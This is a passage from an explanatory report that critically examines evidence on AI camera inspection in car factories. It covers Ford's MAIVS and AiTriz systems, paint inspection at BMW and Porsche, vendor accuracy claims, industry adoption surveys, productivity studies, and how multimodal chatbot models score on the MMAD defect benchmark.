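If 400,000 is the number of all flags, the false reject rate can't be above about 0.27%, even if every flag was wrong. That would be far better than the 10.9% in the Bosch needle test, though it is easier to see that a connector is loose than to judge whether a grinding mark is acceptable. If Ford counted only the flags that operators confirmed, the 400,000 would leave out false alarms, and the 0.27% limit would not hold.

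Escapes have no such limit. Suppose 300,000 of the flags were real defects. All of these detection rates would fit Ford's totals:

| Detection rate | Defects on the line | Escapes |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | about 316,000 | about 16,000 |
| 80% | 375,000 | 75,000 |
| 50% | 600,000 | 300,000 |

The Hangzhou plant reports a much lower flag rate. MAIVS inspected 840,000 components there and intercepted nearly 100 potential defects, or about one per 8,400 components. The plant may assemble cars more carefully, or its stations may have easier checks, use a higher threshold for flagging, or miss more defects. The two sites may also count different things. The Hangzhou station checks hundreds of chassis components on each car. If it checked 200 per car, 840,000 components would be only 4,200 cars, and about one car in 42 would have had a flag.

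Even for the North American total, the period covered is unclear. *How Ford is using AI, augmented-reality and 3D printing to improve quality* (Bend Bulletin, 2024), a reprint of a Detroit News article, reports that MAIVS made more than 60 million inspections in 2023 at about 20 plants worldwide. The 150 million must therefore leave out some plants or some years, and the flag rate may have changed considerably over the period.

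### Oil-pump seals at Van Dyke

The same article has the best evidence that MAIVS reduced the number of faulty parts. Ford's Van Dyke plant in Michigan makes transmissions, some of which contain an electric oil pump that cools a hybrid vehicle's motor. The pump has a round rubber seal that workers call a squish tube. In 2023, pumps with faulty seals were getting into transmissions, and in January 2024 Ford installed MAIVS to check the seals.

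| Period | Pumps rejected for faulty seals |
|---|---|
| June 2023 (the highest ever) | 63 |
| Average month in 2023 | 35 |
| December 2023 | 26 |
| January 2024 | 17 |
| February 2024 | 13 |
| March 2024 | 0 |
| Each month to the end of summer | 0 |

Chance can't explain the absence of rejected pumps from March to August. At December's rate, those six months would have produced 156. By the rule of three, zero rejections in six months puts the 95% upper limit on the true rate at half a pump a month.

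The camera's share of the fall is less certain. The number had already dropped from 63 to 26 before Ford installed it. June was the worst month on record, and a record month is usually followed by a more ordinary one whatever anyone does, so December is a fairer starting point. The number also fell gradually after installation. If the camera had caught every bad seal from its first day, the number should have dropped almost at once, apart from pumps already further along the line. Ford may have needed two months to tune the camera, or engineers may have fixed something else in the meantime.

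The article doesn't report how many seals the camera rejected after March, which would resolve much of the uncertainty about the decline. Rejecting 20 or 30 a month would mean the camera was catching defects that had previously got through, while rejecting almost none would mean the seals had improved, perhaps because operators now learned of each mistake within seconds. The plant would benefit either way, but only the first would be a gain in detection. The article also doesn't give the number of pumps built, so a drop in production could account for part of the decline too.

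Still, Van Dyke's figures track one fault month by month, and they count bad pumps rather than the camera's own flags. The camera probably accounts for much of the last drop, from 26 to zero. But Ford doesn't report trying a human inspector at that station, so the figures don't show whether the camera did better than a person would have.

### Live video at Dearborn

Ford's second system, AiTriz, analyzes live video instead of single photographs. Ford introduced it in December 2024 and named it after its developer in Spain, Beatriz García Colado, according to MENA TECH's *Ford Uses Two Different AI Systems for Quality Control in Its Factories* (2025). It can detect a part that is out of place by about a millimetre. In 2025 it was running at 35 North American stations, while MAIVS had about 700.

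Video helps when a worker walks in front of the camera or a metal part blocks the view. If something blocked the view a tenth of the time, a single photograph would fail on one vehicle in ten, while three frames taken at well-separated moments would all fail on only one in a thousand. The same obstruction would block three frames taken within a second, so the vehicle has to stay in view for longer than the obstruction does. More frames also mean more chances of a false alarm, as with the 36 pictures of each Bosch needle, unless the software reports a defect only when it appears in several frames.

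Patrick Fry, an engineering manager at the Dearborn Truck Plant, which builds more than 300,000 F-150 pickups a year, said that many electrical faults used to be found only at the final inspection. Workers then often had to remove seats or floor mats to reach them. As with Barger's connector, those faults were already being found at the final inspection, so Fry's example doesn't show whether fewer of them now leave the plant.

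MVPro Media's *From Recall Crisis to Vision-Driven Precision* describes AiTriz as a set of convolutional networks that can handle changes in brightness, reflective surfaces and parts at slight angles. That would be a considerable achievement, because some of the anomaly detectors tested on MVTec AD 2 lost nearly half their score when the light changed. But the article gives no error rates for either steady or changing light.

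### Do the cameras explain Ford's ranking?

In June 2026, Ford came first among mass-market brands in the J.D. Power Initial Quality Study, a large US survey of people who recently bought or leased a new car. Owners reported 152 problems per 100 Fords in the first 90 days, compared with an industry average of 175, according to J.D. Power's *Connectivity Problems Hamper Major Improvements in New-Vehicle Quality* (2026). Ford had last led the mass-market brands in 2010.

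The survey covers much that no inspection camera could detect. J.D. Power put 227 questions to 78,514 owners and added repair records from dealers. Owners can report features they find awkward as well as ones that are broken. Cupholders, which are now easier to reach and hold more sizes of cup, contributed most to the industry's improvement that year. Inspection would not catch a badly placed cupholder, because it is where the designers put it.

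Ford's (2026) announcement of the ranking says its biggest improvement was in infotainment, which includes the touchscreen and phone connections. Ford now scores 11 points better than the industry average in that category and attributes the improvement to software. If those points are on the survey's scale, infotainment accounts for nearly half of Ford's 23-point lead over the average car.

Cameras alone don't easily explain the timing of Ford's improvement either. Its score improved by 41 points in a year, so it must have been 193 in 2025, slightly worse than that year's industry average of 192. Hundreds of MAIVS stations were already working by then. In 2023, the year of the 60 million inspections, Ford ranked 15th among mainstream brands. The number of stations has since grown from about 300 to more than 1,000, so the cameras may well have contributed, but Ford changed many other things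 over the same years.

At its Kentucky Truck Plant, for example, Ford added 1,200 inspections, 203 inspectors and 72 new technology tests for the 2026 Expedition, a large SUV. It also used six times as many AI inspection tools as for the previous year's launch. If the Expedition has fewer faults, any of these changes could be the reason, as could better parts from suppliers. Ford evidently didn't expect the cameras to do the work alone, since it also added inspectors.

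Ford gives the cameras a small part in its own explanation. In 2023 it merged its engineering, manufacturing, supply-chain and quality teams into one organisation, where it replaced about two-thirds of the senior leaders. It hired veteran engineers to review designs, and working earlier with suppliers cut launch problems by 30%. Ford mentions AI vision as one example of its investments that support operators' ideas. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* that chief executive Jim Farley mentioned the vision tools to Bloomberg TV but credited "most of all" the "old-fashioned hard work" of Ford's staff.

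J.D. Power also gives awards to individual plants, based only on defects and malfunctions and leaving out design, which is closer to what a camera could influence. The platinum and gold awards in the 2026 announcement went to plants run by Toyota, Hyundai Motor Group and Porsche, and none went to a Ford plant. In the Americas, the gold award went to the Mexican plant that builds the Kia K4.

Ford probably already has the data to isolate the effect of its cameras. Because it added them over several years, it could compare the change in faults at stations that got a camera with the change at stations still waiting for one. It could also check whether warranty claims for visible faults, such as loose connectors, fell faster than claims for faults no camera can see. The Van Dyke figures offer a small before-and-after comparison, but they don't include stations still waiting for a camera.

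### Recalls and what they measure

While its ranking was rising, Ford was also setting records for recalls. It issued 153 in the United States in 2025, almost double the previous record for a single year, and they covered nearly 13 million vehicles, according to AutoGuide's *Ford Sets A Record For Most Recalls Ever Issued*. Toyota came second by number of vehicles, with 3.2 million in 15 recalls (Motor1, 2025). Across all manufacturers, the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), counted 891 vehicle recalls covering 29.3 million vehicles in its *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026). Ford's share was therefore about 17% of the recalls and 44% of the vehicles.

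The pattern continued in 2026. By 28 July, Ford had recalled 13.5 million vehicles in 61 campaigns, just over half of the 26.7 million recalled across the industry, according to Carscoops' *Ford Hit 13.5 Million Recalls This Year* (2026).

These recall numbers are weak evidence against the cameras, and the ranking has much the same limits as evidence in their favor. Recalls often concern old cars. Ford had issued 94 recalls by the time MENA TECH wrote about AiTriz in 2025, and most of the affected vehicles dated from before 2023, when Ford had far fewer stations. About 40 of the year's 153 recalls involved software fixes that were incomplete or that Ford couldn't verify.

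Pressure from the regulator also raises the recall count. NHTSA labels a recall "influenced" when its own inquiries helped bring it about. It gave that label to 40 vehicle recalls in 2024, accounting for 30% of all recalled vehicles, and to 102 in 2025, accounting for 51%. Those totals include every manufacturer, but *Ford has spent 18 months trying to fix quality problem* (LaReau, 2025) quotes Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, making the same point about Ford. Brooks said it looks like a "quality disaster" to outsiders who don't know how hard NHTSA has pressed the company.

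Some recalls do involve new cars, and one from July 2026 shows a limit of visual inspection. Ford recalled 79,579 Explorer and Lincoln Aviator SUVs, all less than a year old, because the driver's seat could recline by itself and trap someone behind it. Engineers traced the fault to a motor from a new supplier, which can register the wrong seat position when the car moves the seat to a saved setting. A camera checking that the specified motor was installed and plugged in correctly would have passed every car.

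Nissan's recall of 149 Altima sedans involved an error closer to the kind cameras are meant to catch. Its plant in Canton, Mississippi, spent the first two days of December 2025 installing passenger airbags with the wrong bolts, according to Jalopnik's *Nissan Spent 2 Days Installing Altima Airbags With The Wrong Bolts* (2026). A camera might have caught this on the first car if the two kinds of bolt look different from the outside, but otherwise it would have passed the whole batch. Assembly errors often come in runs, because one wrong box of bolts affects every car until somebody notices. A detection rate averaged over thousands of parts can therefore depend on only a handful of separate mistakes.

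Recall filings could become useful evidence about inspection cameras. A carmaker has to give the regulator a chronology of how a safety defect was discovered, usually with the production dates and the cause. If the chronology included a camera station inspecting the faulty part and passing it, the filing would document an escape. Ford's totals don't include the number of escapes. Calculating a detection rate would also require the number of defects caught.

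### Paint inspection before and after deep learning

Ford was using cameras to find dirt in paint well before MAIVS. *Automated vision system creates 3D model of Ford cars to detect dirt* (Carroll, 2013) describes a system at three plants, in Michigan, Kentucky and Spain. At the Michigan plant, sixteen cameras took more than 1,000 images of the painted surface, and a computer used them to build a 3D model of the body. The system then varied the strength and angle of the light to find specks.

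Ford said its camera system could find particles smaller than a grain of salt. Project manager Tom Dougan described the targets as "almost beyond the threshold of human detection". He also said that operators had spent 70% of their time searching the vehicle, sometimes finding nothing, and that with the cameras they could spend 90% of their time polishing. That would be three times as much polishing as before if they had spent the other 30% of their time on it.

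Carroll doesn't mention a trained network, and in 2013 deep learning had barely begun to reach factories. The system's advantage over the eye came from many cameras, controlled light and a computer that didn't tire. So when a newer system that uses a network finds specks that people miss, the network may not be the reason. An archived Ford release describes another such system, a station at the Sterling Axle plant that used line-scan cameras and infrared light to assemble flat slices into a 3D image for checking parts.

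BMW automated paint inspection at its Regensburg plant in March 2023. According to Nash, the plant was the first car factory in the world to use automated optical inspection in series production. Ford already had a system in 2013, so this can be true only of the complete process at Regensburg, from photographing the paint to marking the defects for repair. The software records each defect's position, size and shape in a catalogue, which it uses to recognise later defects.

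BMW's Rudolf Hummelsberger was confident that the equipment would catch every speck and bump, however small. That can apply only to the surfaces it can inspect, which exclude edges and joints. At Regensburg, a laser projector marks the areas the cameras haven't covered, and skilled workers inspect only those.

This division of labour is sensible, but it affects how a detection rate should be read. Suppose 90% of paint defects are on surfaces the cameras can see, and the cameras catch 99% of those, or 89.1% of all paint defects on the car. If people catch 80% of the defects on the other surfaces, the plant as a whole catches 97.1%. A company could correctly quote 99% for the cameras, but readers might mistake that for the rate for the whole car. BMW has not published a detection rate for the cameras or for the inspectors they replaced.

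Hummelsberger also named unusual finishes, such as topcoats in several colours, as a likely source of trouble. More customers want them. Each new finish is a distribution shift, and BMW has to evaluate it separately before relying on the system.

Porsche's plant in Leipzig automated the job in the same year. Until then, employees at nine stations in two inspection tunnels had looked for flaws by sight and touch, according to Vision Systems Design. Two robots now carry scanners over the whole exterior of every production car, taking an image for every 2.5 mm of surface. Employees in the finishing tunnel see the defects on a 3D model, with close-up pictures, and correct them by hand. BMW already uses robots to sand and polish some defects in series production.

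Henning Steinborn, who runs the Leipzig paint shop, said that the system helps employees detect even the smallest irregularities, makes the assessment more objective, and makes the work less tiring. Porsche gives no count of defects per car before and after the change. The company should be able to produce a false reject rate fairly easily, since an employee looks closely at every marked spot before repairing it. Measuring how many defects the scanners miss would take more effort, for example by sending a sample of cleared cars through the old tunnels.

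Porsche's Leipzig plant shared the J.D. Power gold award for Europe and Africa with another Porsche plant. The award covers defects of every kind, so crediting the paint scanners with it would be wrong.

### Claims of 99.7%, 99.9% and 100%

Some carmakers publish accuracy figures, and these are always close to perfect. *Fast, efficient, reliable*, an undated BMW release by Hemmerle, describes neural networks that check simple things, such as whether the warning triangle is in its place in the boot. BMW began using such AI in series production in 2018. Employees photograph the part from several angles and mark possible deviations, and a server trains a network on about 100 images, sometimes overnight. BMW reports that reliability reaches 100% after a test run "and possibly some adjustments".

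The release doesn't give the size of the test, so readers can't work out how high the escape rate might still be. The adjustments are a bigger problem, because if engineers changed the network until it got every test picture right, this was no longer a held-out test and a perfect score was inevitable.

The same release reports fewer false rejects. At BMW's press shop in Dingolfing, older inspection cameras sometimes mistook dust or oil on a panel for a fine crack. BMW trained a network on about 100 images each of perfect panels, dusty panels and panels with oil droplets, and reports that these false alarms no longer occur. This compares two kinds of camera, with no human inspector involved. BMW does not say how many false alarms occurred before the change or how many cracks were missed after it. The number of missed cracks would be useful because a network that has learned to disregard oil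 might also disregard a crack with oil on it.

Ford reports 99.9% accuracy for its phone stations in China, with only 15 to 30 sample images and three and a half hours of training. This can't be the accuracy of the Hangzhou stations in daily use unless they miss far more faults than they catch. At 99.9% accuracy, the system would make 840 wrong decisions on 840,000 components. If it flagged only about 100 components, at most 100 of those decisions could be false rejects, and at least 740 would be missed faults. The 99.9% more likely comes from a separate set of pictures with a larger share of faults, but Ford describes no such test.

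The same article includes a more believable figure, for an improvement that owed little to AI. On a motor line, glare from copper pins obscured the cameras' view, and only 50% of units got through the line without rework or another check. Engineers added a red lamp to increase the contrast, and the share rose to 98%.

The Chinese carmaker NIO reports 99.7% "defect recognition accuracy" for an inspection station called Tiantong at its second plant in Hefei. 林 (2026) writes in *汽车的AI“体检”有多硬核*, a Beijing News report from a visit to the plant, that the station solves the industry's problem of low human accuracy. The report gives no figure for human inspectors, so the size of the gain is unknown. It also doesn't define "defect recognition accuracy". The 99.7% would be excellent if it is the share of defects caught, but it would mean little on a line with few defects if it is the share of all items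 judged correctly.

Siemens' *Scalable Visual Quality Inspection Using Artificial Intelligence* reports a "100% inspection rate" for an unnamed carmaker, whose staff used to check stamped parts by hand for splits, strains and missing holes. The figure means that the cameras inspect every part. The page doesn't give the share of defects they find.

Checking every part instead of a sample can by itself greatly increase the number of faults found. Suppose inspectors check one sheet in 20 and catch 85% of the faulty ones in that sample. They find about 4% of all the faulty sheets. A camera that checks every sheet and catches only 70% of the faulty ones finds more than 16 times as many, even though it misses a larger share of the faulty sheets it checks. People could likewise check only a sample when looking for missing holes at General Motors and inspecting spot welds at Audi.

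## Consultancy estimates, sales claims and industry surveys

Carmakers seldom publish how well their inspectors found defects before cameras were installed. Consultancies and software suppliers instead offer general figures that are not specific to any plant. Statistics offices and economists have also surveyed manufacturers about AI, mostly to learn how many use it and whether it makes them more productive.

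### From "feasible" to the finding of a study

The most often repeated figure comes from a 2017 report on German industry, in which the consultancy McKinsey wrote that improvements of "up to 90%" over human inspection "are feasible". The passage on inspection cites no study or sample of plants. It also gives no baseline human detection rate and doesn't define what improves, so the figure could have any of the meanings discussed earlier.

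Later articles and sales pages present this estimate as a McKinsey study's finding that AI detected defects 90% better than people. But "feasible" means only that such an improvement could happen, not that anyone measured it. "Up to" gives only the top of a range. If nine plants improved by 10% and one by 90%, "up to 90%" would be true, although the average improvement would be 18%.

The pages that repeat the figure all depend on one passage, so they add no further evidence. The figure is also an early estimate, from a year before BMW began using neural networks for inspection in series production.

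McKinsey's later *Smart quality in advanced industries* gives a more specific example. It reports that a producer of aluminium coil reached 95% accuracy in detecting visual anomalies after five days of training on about 1,000 anomaly-free images. But 95% accuracy would be unimpressive if few of the test images had anomalies, and McKinsey gives no accuracy figure for human inspectors on the same images.

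### Two numbers from different tasks

Another common claim is that people miss 20% to 30% of defects, while AI finds more than 99%. Watson (2026) makes this claim in *Vision-Based Inspection to Reduce Automotive Defects*, on the website of iFactory, which sells maintenance software that connects to inspection cameras. The page credits Sandia National Laboratories, an "ASQ 2024 Study" and a "Deloitte Manufacturing Analysis", but gives no titles or links.

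The human half of Watson's comparison matches the decades-old research described earlier. Sandia's experiment tested only people, so it can't be the source of the 99.5% to 99.8% that Watson gives for AI. The consultancy Deloitte makes a similar claim in *The Business of Seeing Better*, which puts AI detection rates "close to 100%". It cites no test, and the sentence compares AI with rule-based systems rather than with people. On the same page, Deloitte offers to help install inspection systems.

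Such comparisons pair an average for people across many products with a supplier's best result, usually on a task that suits a camera. An invented example shows how much this can inflate the gain:

| Task | People catch | Camera catches |
|---|---|---|
| Missing bolt | 98% | 99.5% |
| Scratch on paint | 80% | 88% |
| Faint crack in a casting | 62% | 70% |
| Average | 80% | 85.8% |

A supplier could truthfully quote 99.5% for its camera and 80% for people, a gap of almost 20 percentage points. The camera's real advantage is 1.5 points on missing bolts and about six points over all three tasks.

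The detection rate given for human inspectors also varies from page to page. Watson gives 70% to 80%. One iFactory page gives 60% to 70%, against at least 97% for AI, and another, *How AI Vision Inspection Is Revolutionizing Quality Control in Manufacturing*, gives 70% to 85%. Delos' *AI-Powered Quality Assurance*, also a sales page, reports that a drug company's AI inspected vials with 99.7% accuracy and its human inspectors with 94%. If "accuracy" there means the share of defects caught, a camera that catches 97% of defects would beat the lowest of these human figures by 37 percentage points and the highest by three.

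Watson's figures don't agree with one another either. If people miss 20% to 30% of defects and AI misses 0.2% to 0.5%, missed defects should fall by at least 97.5%. The advertised fall is 83%, which would mean that AI misses between 3% and 5%. The page also advertises 37% fewer defects reaching customers, which could be consistent with the 83% if a camera could see fewer than half of those defects.

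A rate as high as 99.8% is also hard to establish. By the rule of three, a supplier would have to test about 1,500 defective parts without a miss, and few car-parts plants have that many examples of one defect. Watson gives no test sizes or false reject rate.

Trade magazines help spread these comparisons. Assembly Magazine and Quality Magazine both printed the same passage on the weaknesses of manual inspection, followed by a table comparing it with AI. The table comes from EasyODM.tech, a supplier of inspection software. A reader who saw it in both magazines might mistake one supplier's claims for two independent reports.

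### What suppliers may know

Suppliers and consultancies can reasonably reply that they see far more plants than any researcher. They may hold audited results that their clients won't let them publish. Buyers also test a system before paying for it, so a supplier whose cameras didn't work would soon run out of customers.

Some buyers test systems carefully. The drug manufacturer that ordered the vial system described earlier required it to match the company's own inspectors on a fixed set of products. Other buyers can see a system at work before ordering. IBM uses its inspection software in its own factories and has invited clients there to watch, according to IBM's *AI visual insights drive manufacturing efficiency gains*. Such a visit shows that the software can run on a real production line, but one that makes IBM's products rather than the client's.

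A supplier's access to many plants is an advantage only if it reports the results from all of them, and trials that went badly seldom become case studies. Suppose a supplier runs a trial at each of 50 plants, with 50 defective parts per trial, and its camera has a 95% chance of catching each one. The chance that a single trial has no misses is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. About four of the 50 trials would therefore have perfect scores by chance, and the supplier could advertise "up to 100%" detection.

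A buyer's test can justify one purchase for one product, but it can't support a general claim about how AI compares with people, especially if nobody else sees the result. Many companies also struggle to judge what they have bought. Statistics Canada (2023) found that 39.8% of enterprises that had adopted advanced technologies, a category much wider than AI cameras, had difficulty determining the effect on their business.

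The wider literature is also less favourable than the sales pages. OECD's *AI in manufacturing*, which draws on published research and interviews with European companies and business associations, counts quality control among the more mature uses of AI. But it also lists problems with AI inspection, including changing light, subtle defects, the need for large labelled datasets, and high rates of both false positives and false negatives. Systems that routinely found 99.8% of defects with few false alarms would not have such high error rates.

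McKinsey or a supplier could make its estimate checkable without naming a client. It would need to publish how many plants the estimate covers, how it chose them, and any trials that clients abandoned. It would also need to give the figures listed earlier for a complete claim for each plant. The median result would be more useful than the best one. An outside auditor could confirm that the anonymous figures match the clients' records.

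### Counting the companies that use AI

Adoption could be indirect evidence for the sales pages' claims, since most manufacturers should want cameras that superior, but surveys disagree widely about how many manufacturers use AI at all. In 2021, 49% of industrial manufacturing leaders told the consultancy KPMG that AI was "fully functional at scale" in their organisation, according to Machine Design's *AI Makes a Deep Impression on Industrial Manufacturing* (2021). US government figures for that year are much lower. *Companies using artificial intelligence, by industry*, a table from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, shows that 95.2% of manufacturing companies used no AI. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a mandatory Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 factories, in which 22.8% used some AI.

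| Source of the 2021 figure | Who answered | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| KPMG | Business leaders | 49% |
| Census Bureau, any use | Factories | 22.8% |
| Census Bureau, named technologies only | Factories | 12.6% |
| NCSES | Companies | 4.8% |

The official figures differ partly because one survey counted factories and the other counted companies. If 95 small companies had one factory each and no AI, and five large companies had ten factories each and used AI in all of them, only 5% of the companies would use AI, but 34% of the factories would (50 of 145). Large companies do adopt AI more often. *AI adoption in America* (McElheran, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports that fewer than 6% of 850,000 US firms surveyed across all sectors in 2018 used any of five AI technologies. Weighted by number of employees, the share was just over 18%.

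The reported share also depends on the questions. The factory survey asked about AI in particular jobs, such as maintenance and sales forecasting, as well as about named technologies. A manager who doesn't think of the plant as using machine learning may still remember that its forecasting software uses it. Counting only the named technologies cuts the share to 12.6%. None of these differences comes close to explaining KPMG's 49%. KPMG surveyed business leaders answering for a whole organisation, whereas the government's surveys cover many small firms that a consultancy is unlikely to approach.

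Newer figures conflict in the same way. The National Association of Manufacturers' *AI’s Rising Power in Manufacturing Spurs Call for Smarter AI Policy Solutions* reports that 51% of manufacturers use AI in their operations. But 87% of US manufacturing facilities had none in 2026, according to a software company's analysis of Census Bureau data, reported in *AI Adoption in U.S. Manufacturing Has Quadrupled* (2026). In a Manufacturing Leadership Council survey, more than 75% of respondents described their AI use in manufacturing as immature.

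iFactory, citing a 2024 McKinsey report, puts the share of manufacturers that are introducing AI visual inspection, or plan to do so in the next year and a half, at 76%. Because this includes manufacturers that are only planning, many of them may not use it yet. iFactory also says the figure is a 23% increase on 2022, which would put the earlier share at 53% if it means percentage points or about 62% if it means a relative rise.

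The official statistics closest to inspection are those on machine vision, which was one of the five technologies in the 2018 US survey. The EU's survey covers seven, according to Statistics Netherlands' *AI technologies* (2025), including image recognition, which identifies objects or people from images. That category could include cameras that recognise faces at the factory gate as well as those that find scratches. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* reports that in 2021, outside the information and professional services sectors, the share of EU companies using each technology ranged from less than 1% to 4%, so at most about 4% of manufacturers used image recognition.

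The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports that AI use among EU businesses rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20% in 2025, but that the most common use in 2025 was analysing written language. The total is therefore weak evidence of how widely cameras are used on production lines. Inzonex's *How EU manufacturers use AI*, which cites Eurostat data, reports that even among manufacturers that used AI in 2024, only 26.2% used it in production processes, of which inspection is only one, while slightly more used it for marketing and sales.

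Car plants probably use more AI than the average factory. An industry survey reported by VentureBeat placed carmakers and their suppliers among the top three kinds of manufacturer deploying it. None of these surveys measured whether the systems found more defects than human inspectors had.

### AI and productivity in American factories

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of what happens after factories adopt AI. It links the same Census survey of about 28,500 factories to records of output, staff and equipment. Managers reported whether they used AI in six business functions, including quality control, and whether they used technologies such as machine vision and AI-enabled robots. The researchers combined all the answers into one index.

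Their first comparison allowed for differences in size, age, industry, equipment, management and other digital technology. Factories whose index was one standard deviation higher got about 1.3% less output from the same labour and equipment.

Well-run factories may be more likely to adopt AI, which would hide some of the loss. The researchers therefore looked for something that affects AI use but has no other effect on productivity. They chose whether the manager had named a lack of AI expertise as a reason for avoiding or delaying AI. Factories whose managers didn't name it scored 0.083 standard deviations higher on the AI index, and their output per worker was about 6% lower. If AI caused that whole difference, the effect of one full standard deviation follows by division (on a logarithmic scale):

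−0.064 ÷ 0.083 = −0.77

This means output per worker fell by about 54%. When equipment is also counted, the estimated loss is 44%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 65%.

There is reason to doubt losses this large, because the calculation multiplies a small difference by about 12, including any part of the 6% that has another cause. For example, managers who have never thought about AI have no reason to report a lack of expertise, and their factories may be less productive for other reasons.

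McElheran and colleagues checked for this in two groups where expertise made no clear difference to AI use: workshops that make small custom orders and companies with a single factory. Neither group showed a significant productivity gap, which supports their method, but both estimates are too imprecise to rule out a gap of 6%. The researchers also say that the 44% applies only to factories whose decision to use AI depended on expertise, about 3% of the sample, and should not be taken as typical of adopters.

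Their third comparison avoids the question about expertise. It follows about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012, when they assume almost none used AI, to 2017. Firms with an index one standard deviation higher lost about 2% in productivity. From 2017 to 2021, those that had used more AI grew slightly faster, by 0.8% in employment and 0.3% in output per worker. The growth figures leave out firms that closed, so they may be too favourable.

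The researchers call this dip and recovery a J-curve, and attribute the dip to the cost of reorganising production around the new technology. They called their evidence "causal" in the abstract of an earlier version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*. They dropped that word from the December 2025 abstract, but the conclusion still says that AI adoption "causes" short-term losses. The 2% loss is the more believable estimate for an ordinary adopter, and the evidence for a later recovery is weaker than that for the dip.

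Factories at least 25 years old did worst. Established management practices declined there with AI adoption, particularly shop-floor workers' review of production figures, and the researchers estimate that this decline accounts for about half of the loss. Something similar could happen with inspection, because a person who checks welds may also warn the welding team when something starts to go wrong. A plant that replaces that person with a camera would need another way to pass on the warning. The survey didn't cover this.

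None of these results can be attributed to inspection, because a factory that used AI for sales forecasting and one that used it to find cracks could have similar scores on the index. McElheran and colleagues write that low adoption and the Census Bureau's confidentiality rules prevented a breakdown by use. Their remarks on inspection are assumptions. In a footnote, they write that a trained system "will eventually outperform human vision" at finding defects, but they don't cite an inspection test. Elsewhere they write that machine vision overtook people in 2015. They base this on ImageNet, a test of naming objects in ordinary photographs, where the machine error rate was 5% and the human rate was 5.1%.

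Even with a breakdown by use, productivity would be a poor measure of detection. Suppose a factory makes 1,000 parts, ten of them defective, and its inspectors catch eight and reject no good parts. It ships 992. A new camera catches all ten but also rejects 2% of the good parts, so the factory ships 970. Output falls by about 2%, while the detection rate rises from 80% to 100%.

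## General-purpose models given inspection work

The factory survey combined every kind of AI into one index. To see more directly how inspection networks relate to chatbots, researchers have run many trials since 2024 in which they give a multimodal model a picture of a part and ask whether the part is defective. The models have mostly done worse than human experts at finding defects, though they are good at identifying the product.

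### How a picture becomes tokens

A chatbot's language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words converted into lists of numbers. A multimodal model turns a picture into lists of the same kind. In LLaVA, an early open model that *SemiFA* (2026) describes, an image encoder called CLIP ViT-L/14 cuts the picture into squares 14 pixels wide and calculates a list of numbers for each. A "projection layer" then converts these lists into the format the language model uses for words.

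A picture 336 pixels square gives 24 × 24 = 576 image tokens. The question "Is this part defective?" adds a few more tokens. The language model processes them all together and calculates a probability for every possible next token. If "Yes" gets 70% and "No" gets 30%, the user will probably see "Yes".

General-purpose models can lose fine detail before they start analysing an image. According to *A Hybrid Vision-Language Architecture for Automated Defect Reasoning and Report Generation* (2026), most of their encoders shrink pictures to 224 or 336 pixels square, which is enough to hide small defects. If the 1,100 mm wide strip of car roof in Hannula's design were shrunk to 336 pixels across, each pixel would cover about 3.3 mm, and a scratch 0.2 mm wide would fill only 6% of a pixel's width. If clean paint had a brightness of 2 and the scratch 8, the pixel containing the scratch would have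 a brightness of about 2.4.

Bosch's station also shrinks its shaft pictures to 224 pixels, but its engineers aimed the camera at a single needle. Users of a multimodal model can send close-ups too, and newer models accept larger pictures. Larger pictures need more computing, since doubling a picture's width and height gives four times as many tokens.

An experiment with drone photographs shows that the loss of detail affects some tasks much more than others. In *InspectVLM*, Wallace, Corley and Lwowski (2025) retrained a small vision-language model on about 290,000 pictures of wind turbines, roofs and solar farms, then compared it with ordinary networks trained for one task each. The retrained model flagged 89.5% of the pictures that had something wrong in them, against 59.3% for the ordinary network, and a larger share of its alarms were right. But it found only 19.8% of fine cracks in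 turbines when it had to draw a box around each one, compared with 43.7% for the ordinary network, and some of its boxes covered most of the picture.

Wallace and colleagues suspect that the image tokens are too coarse for small cracks. They also found that when the training questions hardly varied in wording, the model often gave a memorised answer whatever the picture showed.

### MMAD and its seven questions

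*MMAD* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024) was the first large test of chatbot models on factory defects. It used 8,366 pictures of 38 kinds of product from four public datasets, including MVTec AD. OpenAI's GPT-4V wrote multiple-choice questions from pictures with the defects marked in red, and 26 people spent more than 200 hours checking the questions. The tested models received each picture without the marking, along with one picture of a good item for comparison.

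*ADClaw* (2026) gives scores on the same benchmark for a later model, GPT-5-mini:

| Question | Guessing | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini | Ordinary people | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a defect? | 50% | 68.6% | 64.1% | 86.9% | 95.2% |
| What kind is it? | 25% | 65.8% | 67.4% | 66.3% | 75.0% |
| Where is it? | 25% | 55.6% | 69.1% | 85.6% | 92.3% |
| What does it look like? | 25% | 73.2% | 79.0% | 71.3% | 83.3% |
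| What effect will it have? | 25% | 83.4% | 86.7% | 81.5% | 94.2% |
| What is the product? | 25% | 95.0% | 94.0% | 89.6% | 86.1% |
| Details of the product | 25% | 82.8% | 83.4% | 69.7% | 80.4% |
| Average | 28.6% | 74.9% | 77.7% | 78.7% | 86.7% |

GPT-5-mini's average is almost as high as ordinary people's, but an inspection station mainly needs an answer to the question in the top row, where GPT-5-mini did worse than the older GPT-4o. The four questions below it assume there is a defect. A model may also answer some of them without looking closely, because the effect of a crack on a bottle, for example, is easy to guess.

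The top row averages the share of defective items judged correctly and the share of good items judged correctly. If GPT-4o made both kinds of error equally often, its d′ was about 1.0, compared with 3.3 for the experts. At that error rate, in a batch of 1,000 parts with ten defective, it would catch about seven of the defective parts and reject 311 good ones. The human scores are rough because they come from three experts and five other people who answered a sample of 177 examples.

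A specialised detector does much better on this question. *EAGLE* (2026) reports that PatchCore scored 92.1% on the same average for MVTec AD and 88.0% for VisA, another of MMAD's four sources. PatchCore compares each part with numbers stored from pictures of good ones. It had an advantage because it used a whole set of good pictures, whereas GPT-4o saw one. But a factory has plenty of good parts to photograph, and extra pictures did little for a large open chatbot model that Jiang and colleagues tested. Its scores barely rose after the first picture, and some fell once it had more than eight.

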